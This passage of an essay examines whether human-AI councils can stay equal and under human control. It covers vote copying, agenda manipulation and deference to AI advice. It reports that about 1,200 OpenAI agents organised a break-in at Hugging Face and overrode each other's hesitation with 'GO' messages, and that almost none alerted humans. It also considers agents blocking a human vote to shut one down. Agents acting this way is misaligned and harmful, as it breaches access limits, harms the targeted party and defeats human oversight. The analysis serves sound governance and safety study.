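| Two-thirds majority | 17 copies | Copies decide the result |
| Nine-tenths majority | 80 copies | Copies decide the result |
| Unanimity | Everyone's agreement | Any member can block everything |
| One vote per owner | Enough owners that look independent | Somebody must check who controls each owner |
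| Separate majorities of people and agents | 4 copies and the votes of three people | Copies can block everything |

The obvious remedy is to give each owner one vote, which the register that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make possible. But the company could then set up nine subsidiaries, each owning one agent. To prevent that, an investigator would need access to the companies' records and the authority to refuse a seat. This would give the investigator considerable power over a council whose members are meant to be equals.

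Agents that think alike can have outsized influence on a vote even without copies. Suppose the register works perfectly, but all five agents run on the same model and reach the same view. They need only one of the five people to agree with them for a majority. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, at least one will agree about 97 percent of the time. By comparison, a motion that one person supports passes only half the time if each of the other nine members is equally likely to vote either way.

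The most serious difficulty is stopping an agent when the other agents object. Even if all five people vote to switch it off, they have only half of the ten votes, so the agents can block them. Requiring separate majorities of people and agents doesn't help, because the agents can still refuse. The council could make the accused agent sit out the vote, as Valencia's syndics do in cases from their own canals. The five people could then outvote the remaining four agents, but only if all five agreed, and adding one more copy of an agent would let the agents block them again.

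A safer rule would let any three of the five people stop an agent without asking the others. The agents could still propose repairs, check each other's figures and vote on where to lay new pipes. But people who can switch off the agents are not the agents' peers, so the council would still be under human control, with peer checks operating under it.

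## Would humans and AI agents as peers quietly rebuild hierarchy?

Suppose the town's water council of five people and five AI agents gives each member one vote, stops companies from adding copied votes, and ranks no member above the rest. One member could still end up running the waterworks, because a vote is only one kind of power. A member could also gain control by keeping the computers running, writing the meeting procedure, choosing what comes to a vote, summarizing reports that nobody else reads, or acting before the others can object.

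### Whoever holds the passwords

The media scholar Nathan Schneider calls the way most online communities work "implicit feudalism." Whoever starts a group or runs its server has absolute power over it, and members mostly accept this without noticing. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Implicit feudalism* (2021), he observes that his mother's garden club has written rules for making decisions and settling conflicts, but hardly anyone has ever voted in an election for a Facebook group.

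In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider traces the habit to the electronic bulletin boards that appeared in the late 1970s. A board usually ran on one person's home computer, and other people dialled in by telephone. The owner could delete any message or shut the board down, and had a reason to keep control because they might be legally responsible for what users posted.

Sharing power proved difficult even for owners who tried. LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, let its users make rules by petition. In 1996 its administrators announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat", including a veto over users' decisions, because the world ran on one machine and somebody was legally responsible for it. On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, users could vote to create a new group, but some server operators refused to carry groups that had won the vote.

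Schneider has met a milder version of this problem at Social.coop, a social network server that its members govern. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, he admits that the technical team, which should carry out the members' decisions, sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. He supposes that the members could hire a chief executive to hire and fire the technicians, but this would introduce a hierarchy to enforce democratic decisions.

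Owning the machine doesn't always decide who governs. OneNet, a network of bulletin boards, had a constitution, and its members once voted the founder out of power. Schneider also makes a good objection to studies that find Michels's iron law at work online. If the software includes no way to vote out administrators, they will stay in power whatever the members want, so their staying is evidence about the software rather than about human nature.

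On the water council, an agent would gain this kind of power if it alone held the passwords to the pumps. More likely, a company would own the machines that the agents run on, and its staff could alter or withdraw an agent regardless of what the council decided. The people in charge would then be human, but nobody in the town would have chosen them.

Schneider has recently and reluctantly begun to think that AI could help. Members would write a constitution in ordinary language and give an AI agent the administrator's powers to carry it out. They would then depend on whoever trains and hosts the agent instead of on technicians. Schneider mentions that a large majority could have the right to override the agent, but an override that the agent itself has to carry out offers little protection.

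### Protocols, agendas and summaries

A protocol sets out who acts when and who sees what. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared eight protocols on 25,000 tasks, with teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best one fixed the order of turns but let agents choose their own roles. It did 14 percent better than central coordination and 44 percent better than letting the agents decide everything. No agent was in charge under this protocol, but the agents hadn't chosen the order either, and the choice of protocol had a large effect on the results. A council's standing rules can matter just as much. If a motion passes unless somebody objects within an hour, AI members have an advantage because they never sleep, even though nobody voted to give them one.

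Choosing the agenda can be worth more than several votes. Suppose the water council can afford one project, and its ten members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | New well | Reservoir | Pipe repairs |
| 3 | Reservoir | Pipe repairs | New well |
| 4 | Pipe repairs | New well | Reservoir |

The well beats the reservoir by 7 votes to 3, the reservoir beats the repairs by 6 to 4, and the repairs beat the well by 7 to 3. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. If the council votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the third option always wins. Whoever schedules the votes can therefore choose which project wins, despite having only one vote. An agent that has read every member's past remarks would be good at spotting opportunities to do this. Members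 could draw lots for the order, or rank all the options on one ballot as Debian's developers do, though the ranked ballot would still need a rule for breaking the cycle.

Writing summaries gives an agent a similar power. An agent that condenses 600 pages of inspection reports to one page has to leave out nearly everything, and it may omit a corroded valve without writing anything false. Other members who don't know about the omission can't object to it.

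### Approving what nobody can check

People could ask to see the full reports, but they may not want to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants in five experiments could answer each question or decline to. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to.

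Deference looked foolish in those experiments because the advice was poor. On a real council, the agents would usually be right, and deference would be more sensible and harder to give up. Suppose the agents make 1,000 proposals, of which 990 are sound, and a human member judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time. She will object to about 50 sound proposals and to nine or ten of the 10 bad ones, so more than four in five of her objections will be mistaken. If she approves everything, she will be right 99 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

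Her colleagues will soon find her objections tiresome, and she may stop making them. If she does, all ten bad proposals will pass. Her checking is worthwhile if a bad decision does more than about five times as much harm as delaying a good one, which is probably true of drinking water. But her record of mistaken objections would make it hard for her to argue this.

Someone who stops checking an AI's work may also lose track of what there is to check. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and relied on it even more when they got stuck. One said that the AI "started changing a ton of things at once" in a part of the project the student had never worked on, and that it was hard to know whether it was on the right track. The study's interviews and focus groups show how the problem develops, but not how common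 it is. A person in that position still has the right to reject changes, but no particular reason to reject one rather than another.

The council could slow everything down, for example by making every motion wait a week. That would work if the town had no competitors, but a company that waited a week before each decision might lose its customers to one that let its agents decide at once.

### Losing power without a takeover

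*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence through this kind of pressure even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent, so firms have to attract workers and please customers.

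If AI does the work instead, firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand over more authority. Wages will shrink, so people will have less power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less need to listen to its citizens. These losses also reinforce each other, because firms that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money on influencing the laws that might have restrained them. If governments shared out the profits, people might even become richer while this happened, and so not notice how few decisions they still made.

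This is a serious problem for any plan to make people and agents equals. The human members of the water council have influence partly because the town can't pump water without human workers. Once the agents can run the waterworks alone, the people will keep their five seats but lose the influence they had from being able to stop work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The criticism has some force, because millions of people who lose their wages also stop buying things, and they may riot or vote for parties that promise to shut down the data centers. Any of these could interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put pressure on governments and culture too, but they would have to show that this happens before the backlash.

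Retired people also pose a difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether voters would still influence governments if hardly anyone worked. A law requiring every firm to keep people in charge would also remove much of the pressure within a country, though not from abroad. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the incentives, but its conclusion that the loss could become permanent and even lead to extinction depends on all these defences failing.

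### Leaders among the agents

Agents left to themselves can also develop rules and leaders. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a simple game. In each round, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and didn't know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 reached agreement too.

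The groups also developed preferences that their members hadn't started with. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, new agents chose each about half the time. But agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases. Those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45 percent. Differences like this pushed whole groups towards M. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed the groups' preference.

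Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival letter, and a large enough group of them could overturn the convention. This took 2 percent of the group with one model and 67 percent with another. All four models are now old and nothing was at stake in the choice of letter, so the percentages don't predict what would happen on a real council. But the experiment shows that a few stubborn members can sometimes set the rules for everyone else without holding any office.

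Influence can become unequal even among identical agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on questions, coding and planning, and recorded over 1.5 million interactions. Within each run, every agent used the same model, tools and instructions, but a small number came to do a disproportionate share of the reasoning. The imbalance was greater in larger groups. A statement that drew early responses attracted more of them later, so an agent could gain influence through luck or timing. Michels and Freeman attributed leadership to differences in skill, temperament or friendship, but these agents started with no such differences.

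Doing most of the work isn't the same as having power over others, though. This distinction explains much of the disagreement about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) measured inequality in activity at 0.839 on a scale where 0 means every agent contributes equally and 1 means a single agent contributes everything. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes a hierarchy that formed quickly and suggests that agents may have learned from human writing to defer to popular accounts, while public vote counts steered more attention to accounts that were already ahead.

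But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no lasting authority on Moltbook. A few agents wrote a large share of the comments, but none received a dominant share. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), 9 to 25 agents interacted for about an hour, and different agents led as the subject changed. An hour is too short to tell whether the same few would have kept returning to the lead. The evidence that agents become unequal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that some gain lasting authority over others.

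### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

The largest known case of agents giving each other orders occurred at OpenAI, among the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents on a message board formed something like an organization within days. About 700 of them joined the break-in.

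One agent did more than any other to organize the rest. It had the same task as the agent that had started the message board, but a much larger computing budget, so the earlier agent gave it its notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents passed parts of their assignments on to others, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this one. No one had elected or appointed it, but it had inherited the most useful information and could keep working after others had to stop.

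The agents also developed rules. Shared work had an "owner", and an agent could post "HOLD" to make the others wait or "VETO" to block a plan. When one owner stopped responding, a colleague announced a countdown to allow for a veto, then took over, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. A veto is worth very little with a deadline that short, and a human member would hardly have finished reading the proposal.

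OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one veto that worked as intended. An agent wanted to email a real person to ask for access to data, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which an agent had stopped because it doubted that it had permission to continue. Another agent with no more authority posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization.

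Agents could therefore restrain each other, but they could also talk each other out of restraint. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did.

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Tomer Simon (2026) calls this an "emergent hierarchy", but only in the sense that some agents temporarily directed others. He notes that the evidence doesn't show stable ranks, enforceable orders, or control over resources. The group also depended on machines it didn't control. Many agents, including the break-in's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, and activity fell sharply.

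The agents' training also contributed to this behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and talk to each other through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised other ways to collaborate, and the training had reinforced this. A group of agents with different training might not have organized itself at all.

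The whole account also calls for caution because AI agents did much of the analysis. The three investigators delegated it because the agents they were studying had written tens of thousands of messages and very long records of their reasoning. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. They produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that these analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. A water council with other things to do would rely on AI summaries even more than these three experts, whose only job was to find out what the agents had done.

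### Is a visible hierarchy safer than a hidden one?

Freeman's argument for open structure also applies to agents, because people can question or replace a leader only if they know who it is. Cursor's planners have a known job, and the company can switch them off. At OpenAI, one team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs accidentally erased the board, and agents built another within days.

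Leaders should also be easier to replace among agents than among people. The American printers' union needed clubs and sports leagues to produce members who could take over from a president, whereas the coordinator at OpenAI could start from a file of notes. But those notes contained the agents' mistaken belief that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work, and the agents went to great lengths to prepare for it. If an operator replaces a leader but keeps its notes, the new leader may repeat the old one's errors.

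The best reply is that an official leader could do more damage than an unofficial one. If agents accept "GO" from a peer with no authority, they will probably obey an appointed orchestrator even more readily, so one that went wrong could take the whole group with it. Members of an informal group are at least free to refuse, and some agents at OpenAI did, calling the activity unethical. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the break-in was growing, over 90 percent joined in, so the absence of an official boss protected very little dissent.

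A visible hierarchy may also distract from a hidden one. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups of agents voted for leaders and clearly favoured candidates who rewarded the group. The study measured influence separately, by counting how often agents mentioned each other or nominated each other to speak next. An operator would also need to measure influence separately, because the official leader may not be the agent the others listen to.

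On balance, visible leaders are still safer, provided that people outside the group can remove them and sometimes do. An operator could replace the orchestrator on a random day each month and see whether the work continues. If it stops, the operator can't remove the orchestrator in practice. Unofficial leaders are harder to find. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped which of 626 agents had chosen to trust each other, without access to their messages. A similar map could show an operator which agent the others rely on, but not what that agent is asking them to do.
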